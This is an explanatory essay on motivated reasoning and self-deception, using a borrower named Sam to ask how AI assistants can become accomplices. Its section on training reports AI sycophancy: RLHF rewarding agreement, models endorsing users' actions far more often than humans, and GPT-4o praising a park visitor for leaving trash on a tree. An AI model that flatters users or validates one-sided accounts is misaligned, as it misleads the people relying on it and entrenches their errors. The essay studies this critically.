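# AI assistants as accomplices to self-deception and motivated reasoning

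## Motivated reasoning, self-deception and the AI assistant

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. When it goes far enough, it ends in self-deception, in which the person adopts or keeps a belief because they want to, despite contrary evidence they have or could easily get. Psychologists and philosophers were writing about both long before people could ask a computer questions. Where that older literature describes anyone helping a person reason this way, the helpers are friends, relatives and paid advisers.

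An AI assistant can now play the same part. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language, and many of these requests concern private life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Some people who seek such advice want to find out what to do, others want help justifying what they already want to do or believe about themselves, and many probably want a bit of both.

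### Sam's loan

Sam borrowed 4,000 dollars from a sister for a car repair and spent half of it on a holiday. The sister has found out and is upset. Sam opens an assistant and asks for three things:

- (a) reasons why repayment can wait;
- (b) evidence that families usually treat loans like this one as gifts;
- (c) an opinion on whether the sister is overreacting.

In request (a), Sam asks for *reasons* to support a course of action Sam has in mind. In (b), Sam asks for *evidence* on one side only. In (c), Sam asks for an *interpretation* of the sister's behavior and, by implication, of Sam's own, since if she is overreacting, what Sam did cannot have been so bad.

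The three requests differ in how easily anyone could tell that an answer was wrong. Sam could check a claim about what families do with loans against surveys. Nobody can look up whether Sam's sister is overreacting, and the assistant has only Sam's account to go on. A list of reasons for waiting falls in between, because each reason can be true while the list as a whole makes a poor case. All three requests can also be innocent, for example if Sam has lost a job and needs to explain an honest delay.

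Sam is not an unusual borrower. Dezső and Loewenstein (2012), in *Lenders' blind trust and borrowers' blind spots*, surveyed 971 people about personal loans they had made and received, and found that borrowers remembered loans in ways that favored themselves. For example, they recalled having repaid a larger share than lenders recalled receiving. A Carnegie Mellon University release on the study, *Researcher documents the pitfalls of personal loans* (2012), adds that borrowers who were behind on a loan tended to report that it had been more of a "gift". Lenders whose loans were behind felt less close to the borrower and trusted them less, and borrowers seemed not to notice. Most of the loans caused no misunderstanding. The survey cannot show who misremembered any particular loan, because the lenders and borrowers were describing different transactions. Still, one would expect self-serving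 memory to produce a gap that consistently favors borrowers.

Sam has a motive to see the 4,000 dollars as a gift, because then there would be no debt and the holiday would not be the sister's business. In experiments by Angulo, Goldstein and Norton, which UCLA Anderson Review's *Oversight of Borrowed Money Creates Animosity* describes, participants imagined lending money to a friend. They were angrier when the friend spent it on a video game than when the friend bought a book for a class. When the money was a gift, that difference disappeared. The experiments concerned friends, and siblings may be more or less forgiving.

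### Four terms and how they differ

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the review article that much later work starts from, Kunda (1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" usually means reasoning with a directional goal, which is the risk for Sam.

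*Confirmation bias* overlaps with motivated reasoning but doesn't require a person to want a particular conclusion. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor a person's existing beliefs, expectations or the hypothesis they are testing. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only successive even numbers. If the rule is really "any increasing numbers", every triplet they propose fits, and they never learn that their guess was too narrow. They test the guess badly even though they don't care what the rule is. Motivated reasoning can also work against what a person currently believes. For example, Sam may believe that the money is due and want to stop believing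 it.

Nickerson also distinguishes confirmation bias from deliberate advocacy. A defense lawyer gathers one side of the evidence on purpose, while someone with a confirmation bias does it unwittingly. If Sam makes request (b) knowing that it asks for only one side, as a lawyer would, the request does not in itself distort Sam's beliefs. The distortion begins when Sam treats the resulting list as a summary of all the evidence.

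*Rationalization* means producing reasons for a choice or act that one made on other grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the case of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a 20-dollar bill in her change instead of a one. She notices the mistake but keeps the money, telling herself that a seller who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that everyone keeps wrong change when it favors them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests. The first is whether Dana would have held on to her conclusion, with other justifications or none, if these had not come to mind. The second is whether she would have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money. They offer the tests as signs of rationalization, not as its definition, because even a keen rationalizer sometimes finds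 a good argument. Sam could apply the second test by imagining that someone owed him 4,000 dollars and gave him the same reasons.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" more narrowly, to mean that a person acts first and then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, often going on to adopt them. This fits the holiday, which is over, better than the late repayment, which Sam is still deciding on. Cushman also thinks rationalization is useful on average. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which carry useful information that never took the form of a reason. An infant who instinctively pulls back from an edge, for example, can go on to conclude, correctly, that heights are dangerous. This is a fair warning against treating every after-the-fact reason as a vice. It does less to justify Sam's holiday,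 because Cushman claims only a general benefit and it is hard to see what useful information lay behind that choice.

*Self-deception* refers to the state a person ends up in, whereas the other three terms refer to ways of handling evidence and reasons. Philosophers dispute almost everything about it, including whether anyone does it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes, as a minimum, someone who seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary because of a motive or emotion, and who may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. Her mistake does not come from stupidity or a lack of information.

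Sam knows what the money was for. If Sam comes away from the assistant believing that it was more or less a present, that is self-deception, whereas telling the sister so while knowing better is an ordinary lie. Motivated reasoning need not lead to either, because the wish to believe the money was a present may influence Sam's thinking without convincing Sam.

### Why wanting a belief is not enough

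Kunda's central point is that people cannot simply believe what they like, so someone can want to believe a conclusion and fail. She argues that people who want a conclusion try to be rational about it and to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They draw the conclusion only if they can find enough to support it.

To build a case for a conclusion they want, people generally search memory for facts and rules that favor it. They may combine what they find into new beliefs that also favor it. For example, someone who wants to do well at university remembers past successes more readily than failures, and works out a theory of why a personality like theirs suits academic life. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that a different wish would have led them to a different part. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a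 phrase borrowed from earlier psychologists. People feel fair-minded and have, in a sense, done some honest work. But when they can't find enough support, or someone makes a strong argument on the other side, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Without an assistant, Sam might recall that the sister once said there was no hurry, and that she was slow to repay something herself years ago. These memories give some support to the idea that the money isn't due, but the stated purpose of the loan, the holiday, and the sister's evident distress count against it. If Sam can't remember anything better, Sam may be stuck with the belief that the money is due.

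So the need for a justification protects people somewhat from their own wishes, and it protects them more when a respectable-looking justification is harder to find. Kunda was writing about justifications people think of themselves, but it is a short inference from her account that outside help weakens this protection. An assistant can write ten reasons for waiting in a few seconds, including several that Sam would never have thought of.

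### How an assistant learns to please

Whether the assistant will supply those reasons without comment depends partly on its training. Its underlying language model first learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the people comparing answers tend to favor those that go along with the user's assumptions, the reward model learns that preference and further training can strengthen it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this process mathematically. Strategic incentives may also play a role. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based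 Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) use an economic model to show that a company that wants its product to look reliable can have a strategic reason to lean toward users' beliefs, if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones.

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the evidence supports. Researchers have measured it in ways that are not obviously related. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a situation. An assistant might do well on one of these and badly on another, so a low sycophancy score means little unless the reader knows which behavior was tested.

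Sam's third request calls for a narrower term, *social sycophancy*, which means sycophancy about a person's actions, feelings or self-image rather than about facts. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. In one of the paper's examples, a visitor found no trash bins in a park, left some bags hanging on a tree branch, and asked whether that was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". A human respondent pointed out that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins.

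An assistant can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user. For example, when someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the assistant might reply that they did not, which may be what they hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the published version of a 2025 preprint, reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human answers in the preprint came largely from newspaper-style advice columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit comments, who may judge more harshly than the people one would ordinarily confide in.

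A pleasing answer also doesn't have to contain anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports, from both theory and experiment, that when an AI system chooses information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. A list of real families who forgave loans could have that effect on Sam.

### A friend, a search engine and an assistant

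Sam could have asked a loyal friend, who might well have taken Sam's side. But the friend may know the sister, remember the last loan, or get tired of the subject, and Sam would have to tell someone whose opinion matters about the holiday. That prospect can improve a person's thinking. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and were less prone to several common biases.

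Sam could keep querying a search engine without tiring anyone or having to face anyone afterward. But a search engine traditionally returns pages that strangers wrote about family loans in general, and the opposite view may well be one result further down. Sam would still have to choose among the pages and work out how they apply to this sister and this car, and so would still do most of the justifying.

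The assistant also does that work. It can turn a few sentences from Sam into a well-organized case about this particular loan that sounds carefully thought out. The developer may store the exchange, but nobody Sam knows will hear of it. The assistant is also available at two in the morning, when Sam feels guilty.

Asking again is also easy. Suppose an assistant would tell Sam three times out of four that the sister has a fair complaint. If Sam starts five fresh conversations and the answers vary independently, the chance that the assistant sides with Sam at least once is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Real answers would not be fully independent, since much of the story stays the same each time. But Sam is also unlikely to retell it neutrally, and by the fourth or fifth version may have left out the holiday, which a friend who had heard the earlier versions would notice.

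## What it is to deceive oneself, and how other people take part

An ordinary lie takes two people, one who deceives and one who is deceived. If Sam comes to believe that the sister's money was a present, Sam seems to play both roles, and it is not obvious that one person can.

*Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) traces the difficulty to two assumptions about what "deceive" means. The first is that deceivers always know, or at least correctly believe, that what they get their victim to believe is false. Sam would then have to believe both that the money was a loan, as the deceiver, and that it was a present, as the deceived. Philosophers call this the static puzzle, because it concerns a person's state of mind at a single moment. The second assumption is that deceiving is always intentional. This leads to the dynamic puzzle, in which Sam would have to carry out a plan to fool someone who knows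 all about it.

Neither puzzle shows that self-deception is strictly impossible. A person can believe one thing and also believe its opposite without putting the two together, though believing both in full awareness seems impossible. And a person with a bad enough memory can deceive himself on purpose. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, counting on forgetting that this is false. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. But ordinary self-deceivers do nothing like this, and Sam hasn't either. So philosophers who want to explain the ordinary cases have either described the mind as divided, to keep the deceiver apart from the deceived, or given up the assumptions behind the puzzles.

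### Davidson's divided mind

In essays of the 1980s, the American philosopher Donald Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument with the example of an official who took part in serious crimes and wants to believe that he did not. He has a reason to work at believing this only because he recognizes that his actions implicate him, so that recognition has to persist while the effort goes on. Since he could not succeed with both beliefs in view, Davidson proposes a boundary in the mind between the conflicting attitudes. Other philosophers have gone further and given the deceiving part beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, almost as if it were a second person.

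On this view, Sam already believes that the money is due, and that belief prompts Sam to look for reasons to think otherwise. An assistant that supplies those reasons helps keep the two beliefs apart. It could also help bring them together, because it would not have to teach Sam anything. Asking what Sam told the sister the money was for might be enough, but it might not, since Sam has a motive for keeping the beliefs apart.

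In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends Davidson against two complaints by the philosopher John Heil. Heil argues that Davidson's picture becomes implausible once someone spells out the metaphor of a divided mind, and that other models explain irrationality without any division. The second complaint seems more damaging. If self-deception is the only reason to believe the mind is divided, the division doesn't explain much. Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional tend to agree that an account of it should not posit divisions that ordinary behavior gives no reason to believe in.

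Mele disputes the premise about motive, arguing that evidence can be threatening even to someone who has not judged it to be the stronger evidence. Sam can wince at the thought of the sister's face without having concluded that she is right.

### Mele's account without intention

Mele gives up both assumptions. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is just to cause them to believe something false. Mele once told his son that some keys were on a desk, wrongly believing that they were, and in this sense he deceived his son without meaning to. Self-deception can be unintentional too, although it differs from an innocent mistake because a wish helps to produce it. Mele proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a person, S, to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

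1. The belief that p is false.
2. S treats data that are relevant to p, or seem to be, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes S to acquire the belief, and does so in a "nondeviant" way.
4. The data S has at the time support not-p better than they support p.

The word "nondeviant" excludes freak causes. If Sam tripped while hunting through old letters for kind words from the sister, hit the floor, and woke up believing that the money was a gift, that would not be self-deception. In 2012, Mele responded to critics by adding two conditions: S must consciously believe there is a significant chance that p is false, and S must reach the belief that p through critical reasoning that S wrongly regards as properly directed.

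The biased treatment can take several forms. A person may fail to see that something counts against the belief they want, as when Sam puts the sister's anger down to a bad week at work. They may even count it in the belief's favor. In Mele's example, a classmate refuses to date Sid and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get. A person may also keep focusing on the pleasant evidence instead of the rest, or collect evidence from only one side, as in request (b), which asks for evidence that families usually treat such loans as gifts.

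Sam types that request deliberately. Mele's account of self-deception without intention allows for this, because a person can intend each step without intending to be deceived. He describes Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. Because it comforts her, she deliberately lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and turns her mind from memories of being left behind while he played ball with her brothers. As a result she may come to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else, though she never set out to believe it.

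If Mele is right, Sam may not know, even deep down, that it was a loan. Sam may have only a suspicion and one-sided evidence. Telling Sam "You know perfectly well that it was a loan" could then be false, and an assistant would do better to supply the missing evidence than to appeal to a hidden conviction.

Mele also says that his fourth condition is not necessary. Suppose an assistant finds Sam a dozen true stories of families who forgave loans. Sam's evidence might now favor the gift theory on balance, so Sam would no longer be believing against the evidence in hand. Mele would still call Sam self-deceived, other things being equal, if much better evidence to the contrary was readily available and Sam missed it because the search was biased, however competently the assistant carried it out.

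Critics of Mele ask why wishes bias belief only some of the time. Sam presumably wants many things to be true, including that the car will never break down again, and doesn't believe them all. Some philosophers reply that people intend to deceive themselves in one case and not in the other. Mele points out that something must then explain why the intention arose in only one case, and that the same thing might explain the bias without any intention. He suggests that it is how much people think they would lose by being wrong. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers. He is easily convinced that it doesn't. If he worked for a fair-trade organization, he would lose credibility by being wrong, and he would look harder. Sam, alone with a phone at two in the morning, loses almost nothing by being wrong until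 the next conversation with the sister. An assistant that mentions that conversation may make Sam more careful without disputing any facts.

A harder objection concerns people who behave as though they know the truth. Ellen insists that she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher, and leaves an email about her performance unopened. It is hard to see why she would avoid all this if she didn't know what she would find. Mele thinks a suspicion would be enough. That is plausible for much avoidance, since people put off opening worrying letters without knowing what is in them. It is less convincing when people avoid bad news so precisely that they seem to know exactly where it is. Some of Mele's defenders answer that such people aren't deceived and are only refusing to think about something they believe. An assistant may be unable to tell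 whether someone suspects the truth or knows it. If Sam changes the subject whenever the holiday comes up, that fits both equally well.

### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers asked why natural selection would leave people able to deceive themselves, and answered that it helps them lie to others. Conscious liars may give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice, while people who believe their own story have nothing to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that sincere believers are spared the mental effort of maintaining a lie and may face less retaliation if the truth comes out. Thinking too well of themselves also lets people show more confidence than the facts warrant, which has social advantages. Von Hippel and Trivers explain that one person can be both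 deceiver and deceived because some mental processes are separate from others. For example, an unconscious memory can differ from a conscious one.

The argument's weakest point is that it depends on liars being at real risk of detection. Studies that the Encyclopedia cites suggest that people are poor at spotting lies, and if liars mostly get away with it, self-deception gives them less of an advantage. Mele also points out that if the truth survives as an unconscious belief, it may produce telltale signs of its own, so people would deceive others better if they lost the true belief altogether. *Self-deception is adaptive in itself* (Egan, 2011) offers a rival explanation, arguing that the benefits to the individual could be enough to explain why the capacity evolved. *Protesting too much* (McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec) offers another, treating some self-deceptive statements as signals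 that people send to themselves, which would help to explain why such statements can sound like rituals.

On the evolutionary account, Sam needs to convince the sister. Sam would have little reason to be sincere with the assistant, because Sam could lie to it calmly and typed text wouldn't reveal a croaky voice. The assistant would prepare Sam for the later conversation by producing a false version of events that Sam can believe and then repeat to the sister sincerely.

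Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, thinks Sam is not deceiving her, because to deceive someone you must be aware that you don't believe what you're telling them. Sam would be passing on a distorted belief. But Sam could still bear some responsibility for misleading her, much as drunk drivers are responsible for what they do because they are responsible for drinking.

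### Getting other people to help

All three accounts mainly describe what happens in one person's mind. In 1988 the philosopher William Ruddick complained of a "serious individualistic bias" in the discussion of self-deception, and Wehofsits, who quotes him, thinks it persists. People look to others to confirm what they think of themselves, especially when they have doubts. Wehofsits calls those who become involved in someone else's self-deception, willingly or not, "accomplices".

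Sometimes the accomplice is fooled as well. In what Ruddick called joint self-deception, a woman with cancer believes against the evidence that she will recover, a friend who dreads losing her comes to believe it for a similar reason, and each reassures the other. In other cases the accomplice is not fooled. Wehofsits describes a despotic boss who lets his employees know that he wants to hear how brilliant he is. They tell him so because they depend on his goodwill, and he probably asks the ones who are least likely to object. An assistant can play a part without sharing Sam's hopes, so it is more like the boss's employees, although it does not risk losing a job as they do.

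The philosopher Roy Dings (2017) divided the ways self-deceivers use other people into two kinds of strategy. In a *situating* strategy, the self-deceiver seeks out people who already agree or avoids those who don't. In a *persuasive* strategy, they get others to agree by withholding information or misleading them. Dings's example of misleading is Eleanor, who drops the names of famous authors so that people treat her as highly intellectual, and then believes she is because they treat her that way.

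Sam can do both in a few minutes. Sam is situating when he or she takes the question to an assistant and avoids the cousin who was there when the sister handed over the money. Leaving out the holiday is persuasion by withholding. Sam may not notice doing either. In Mele's own example, a husband with good evidence that his wife is having an affair asks her for an "explanation", or suggests an innocent one for her approval, and so recruits her help without intending to. Someone who asks an assistant "She's probably just stressed about money, right?" is inviting it to help in the same way.

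Wehofsits argues that the more clearly people recognize that they are deceiving others to get reassurance, the less reassurance they are likely to get. If Sam leaves the holiday out of the story as a trick, Sam will remember the trick when the kind answer comes. The answer will be much more reassuring if Sam left the holiday out only because it seemed irrelevant.

The final step is to treat the answer as if it came from someone who had looked into the matter independently. Suppose Sam thinks there is a 30% chance that the sister is overreacting, and asks a friend who knows them both. The friend would agree with Sam 80% of the time if the sister is overreacting and 20% of the time if she isn't. By Bayes' rule, the friend's agreement multiplies the odds by four and should raise Sam's estimate to about 63%. Suppose instead that Sam asks an assistant and leaves out the holiday. The assistant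 reads nearly the same story whether or not the sister is overreacting, so it might agree 90% of the time if she is and 85% of the time if she isn't. Its agreement should raise Sam's estimate to only about 31%. If Sam gives it the same weight as the friend's, the estimate rises by about 33 percentage points when it should rise by about one. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the person who wants the adviser to agree also controls what the adviser is told.

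On Dings's view, self-deception is social only if the person would not have deceived themselves without other people. Sam meets this test if Sam's own memories gave too little support for the gift theory and the assistant's reasons supplied the rest. But for the belief to be self-deception at all, Sam's own wish must also help cause it. The Encyclopedia points out that if social support were the main cause of the belief, the person would simply be the victim of someone else's unwitting deception. If an assistant invents a rule that money lent between siblings counts as a gift after a year, and Sam believes it only because the assistant is usually reliable, Sam has been misinformed, and it would be unfair to call that self-deception.

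## How people protect beliefs they want: the experiments

Sam is self-deceived only if Sam's own wish influences what Sam believes, and nobody can observe that influence directly. Psychologists and economists test for it by giving people the same evidence but different reasons to like or dislike it, or by changing how easily people can avoid a fact or excuse an act. They then check whether beliefs or behavior change. The stakes are usually small, and none of the experiments below involved an AI assistant.

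### Waiting for better news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the trick. Some people believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, which was bad news only for the people who thought green meant they were free of the deficiency. They watched the strip for longer before accepting the result.

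The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes this double standard as a difference between two questions. When people like a conclusion, they ask "Can I believe this?", and they usually can, because there is some evidence for almost anything. When they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually find a flaw that gives them a reason not to. Sam can believe the money was a gift because the sister once said there was no hurry, and may not feel obliged to believe it was a loan if nobody wrote anything down.

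It follows that people should sometimes reason better about conclusions they dislike. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using another of Peter Wason's puzzles. In the original version, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Typically, only about 20% of people get this right, and most of the others fail to pick the 7.

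Dawson and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort 44 students into those with strong, changeable emotions and those without. The students then tested the rule that everyone with one of these temperaments in a supposed study of monks and rabbis had died early. The experimenters chose at random which temperament the rule mentioned. The students were given four cards showing the two temperaments, an early death and a late death, and solving the puzzle required checking the late-death card. Among students whose own temperament the rule linked to early death, 46% solved it, compared with 10% of the others.

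So a wish can improve someone's reasoning, at least about a claim they want to reject. Sam might therefore find a real weakness in the sister's complaint. But it would be a mistake for Sam to then accept the gift theory without looking for the equivalent of the late-death card, such as a message in which Sam promised to pay her back.

### Declining to look

People can also protect a belief by not collecting the evidence. Kuang, Dana and Weber studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* by having people divide money with a stranger. In the basic version, a chooser can take 6 dollars and leave the stranger 1, or take 5 and leave the stranger 5. Most people choose the even split, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a summary of the work on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

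In another version, the chooser still gets either 6 dollars or 5 but doesn't know what the stranger will get. The stranger's payoffs are equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking 6 gives the stranger 5. The chooser can find out which for free by clicking a button. Many people didn't click, and fair choices became less common.

This is odd behavior for anyone who would have shared in the plain version. Suppose a chooser values a dollar for the stranger at *w* times a dollar for themselves. In the plain version, they should share if 5 + 5*w* is greater than 6 + *w*, which is true when *w* is greater than 1/4. In the hidden version, taking 6 without looking leaves the stranger 3 dollars on average, so it is worth 6 + 3*w*. Looking and then choosing the better option is worth 5 + 5*w* half the time and 6 + 5*w* the other half, or 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Looking is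 therefore better than not looking when *w* is greater than 1/4, as in the plain version. If people cared only about who gets what, everyone who would share in the plain version would click.

Some of them must care about something else, plausibly about avoiding seeing themselves as a person who cost a stranger 4 dollars to gain 1. Another version of the game fits this explanation. Two people choose at once, and the stranger loses out only if both choose selfishly. Each is then much more likely to take the 6 dollars, since neither is solely to blame.

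Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reran the hidden-payoff experiment double-blind, with controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result. Participants were therefore probably trying, at least in part, to look good to themselves and not just to the experimenters.

Sam's equivalent of this button is a message to the sister, which would reveal whether she is short of money this month. As long as Sam doesn't send it, Sam can put off repaying her and still feel like a considerate sibling. Asking an assistant whether the delay is reasonable may feel to Sam like looking into the matter, but it can't reveal whether she needs the money, because the assistant doesn't know her finances either.

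### Finding an excuse

Sometimes people know the facts and need only a reason to feel better about them. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) asked people to roll a die under a cup and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody else could see the die, so no individual liar could be caught, but a group's average could still reveal lying because honest reports of a fair die should average 3.5.

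Some participants rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll was meant to count. Judging from their reports, they seemed to be giving the highest of the three. If everyone did this, the reports would average 4.96, and 42% would be sixes instead of the 17% expected from a single roll. People lied less when they could see only one roll.

The extra rolls made lying neither safer nor more profitable, but someone who rolled a two and then a five could report the five and tell themselves that a five really did come up. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people judged a lie less unethical when it matched one of these extra rolls. The participants knew which roll came first, so they weren't deceived about the die. They were protecting the belief that they were honest people, or honest enough. True stories of other families who forgave a loan could serve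 Sam in the same way, because those events did happen, though not in this family.

Bassarak et al. (2017) note that Shalvi's participants had both produced and seen the extra rolls, so the original experiments couldn't show which of the two made the lie feel justified. An excuse from an assistant could work as well as one Sam thinks of if seeing is enough, but it may work less well if people have to produce the excuse themselves.

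People also need an excuse that fits the act. In experiments by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, some people rated a task they had succeeded at as more important than one they had failed at. These people also cheated on a series of math problems, but only when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional. Because this is a comparison between kinds of people, it can't show that the flattering ratings caused the cheating. But it suggests that a person who is willing to bend the truth in one situation may not do it when the act is harder to explain away.

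### Taking credit for the answer key

The experiments that come closest to self-deception in the full sense test whether people who cheat come to believe their scores reflect their ability. Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely introduced the method in 2011. They gave students a ten-question general-knowledge test, and half the students had the answers printed at the bottom of the page. These students scored higher. Everyone then looked over a second test, which had no answers on it, and predicted their score. Those who had been given the answers on the first test predicted higher scores than the others but did no better.

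*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up by the same four researchers, gives more detail. They paid 71 people 25 cents per correct answer on each of four tests. Some people had an answer key for the first test, with deliberately vague instructions that it was okay to check answers along the way, "but please do your own work". Those with the key reported an average of 7.89 correct out of 10, against 4.51 for the others. For the second test, people who had had the key predicted 6.28 and scored 4.94. People who had never had a key predicted 5.46 and scored 5.00, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

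Perhaps people predicted high scores only to save face, because a lower prediction might have looked like a confession. The researchers tried to allow for this by letting everyone see the questions before predicting, so that anyone could blame a low prediction on the questions. In one of the 2011 experiments they also paid people for accurate predictions, and those who had been given the answers still predicted scores that were too high. An honest mistake is harder to rule out. Someone who reads an answer and thinks "of course" may misjudge how often they would have got there alone, even if they have no wish to feel clever.

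Journals have since retracted other work by two of the four authors, Gino and Ariely, including a 2012 paper on honesty they co-wrote. The retractions don't concern the answer-key experiments, but they are a good reason to put more weight on other researchers' results with the same method.

Other researchers' results mostly count against the idea that cheating on a test leads people to overpredict their future scores. Undorf, Mah and colleagues, in *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests* (2019), ran four preregistered experiments with 90, 88, 102 and 214 people. Participants used the answers to cheat in all four. Three of the experiments asked people to predict their score on a whole test, as the original experiments had, and cheating led to overprediction in only one, a classroom study that used the original questions. Across these three experiments,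 the data were about 33 times more likely if cheating has no such effect than if it does. When people instead estimated their chance of getting each question right, the evidence against an effect was even stronger.

Honest participants could have hidden the effect, so Undorf and colleagues also looked only at people who had scored higher with the answers than they ever did without them. They again found no sign of it. People may still overpredict their scores in some settings, for example on tests that resemble each other more closely, but it is now doubtful that people who cheat on a test generally come to believe in their own score.

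### When a different starting belief looks like a wish

Even a result that replicates may not show motivated reasoning. People who want a conclusion often had grounds to expect it already, and anyone should examine a surprising result more closely than an expected one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this objection to two common designs. In one, researchers present the same methods with either a conclusion people like or one they dislike. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a political party people support or one they oppose. Both designs change how welcome the information is, but also other things that affect reasoning, such as how well it fits people's prior beliefs.

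In the saliva strip experiment, suppose that everyone starts out thinking they have a 5% chance of the deficiency, and that a strip that is going to turn green does so within 20 seconds half of the time. If the strip hasn't changed after 20 seconds, then by Bayes' rule, people for whom green means healthy should put their chance of having the deficiency at about 9.5%. The strip is still about 90% likely to turn green, so they have good reason to keep watching. People for whom green means ill should already be about 97% sure that they are well, and can reasonably put the strip down. The people who would welcome green would therefore wait longer even if their wishes had no effect on their judgment.

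Those numbers are made up. Ditto and Lopez's participants may well have been both hoping and calculating, and we can't distinguish the two from waiting time alone.

One way to test for bias is to measure what people believe before they see the evidence. In *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should end up at 75%. A person who regularly moved further than they should for news that favored their party, or not far enough for news that didn't, would be showing bias.

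Tappin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who reason more carefully use that skill to protect their political beliefs. They gave all participants a test of problems with tempting wrong answers. People who did well on it generally ended up with beliefs closer to the Bayesian benchmark, and there was little evidence that they were more biased toward their own party. However, the signals were much simpler than real arguments and left less room for clever objections.

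The same paper describes a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda that shows why it matters which response a researcher measures. Women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking among women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than men or women who drank little, but they also substantially raised their estimate of their own risk. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that these women were dismissing the evidence. Similarly, Sam could grumble that the sister is being unfair and still end up believing that the money is due.

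A more direct remedy is to assign the wish at random. An experimenter could give everyone the same test, then promise a randomly chosen half of them a reward for convincing others that they did well. The two groups would start with the same beliefs on average, so any difference in confidence must come from the reward. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test has to vary the wish experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly for political beliefs.

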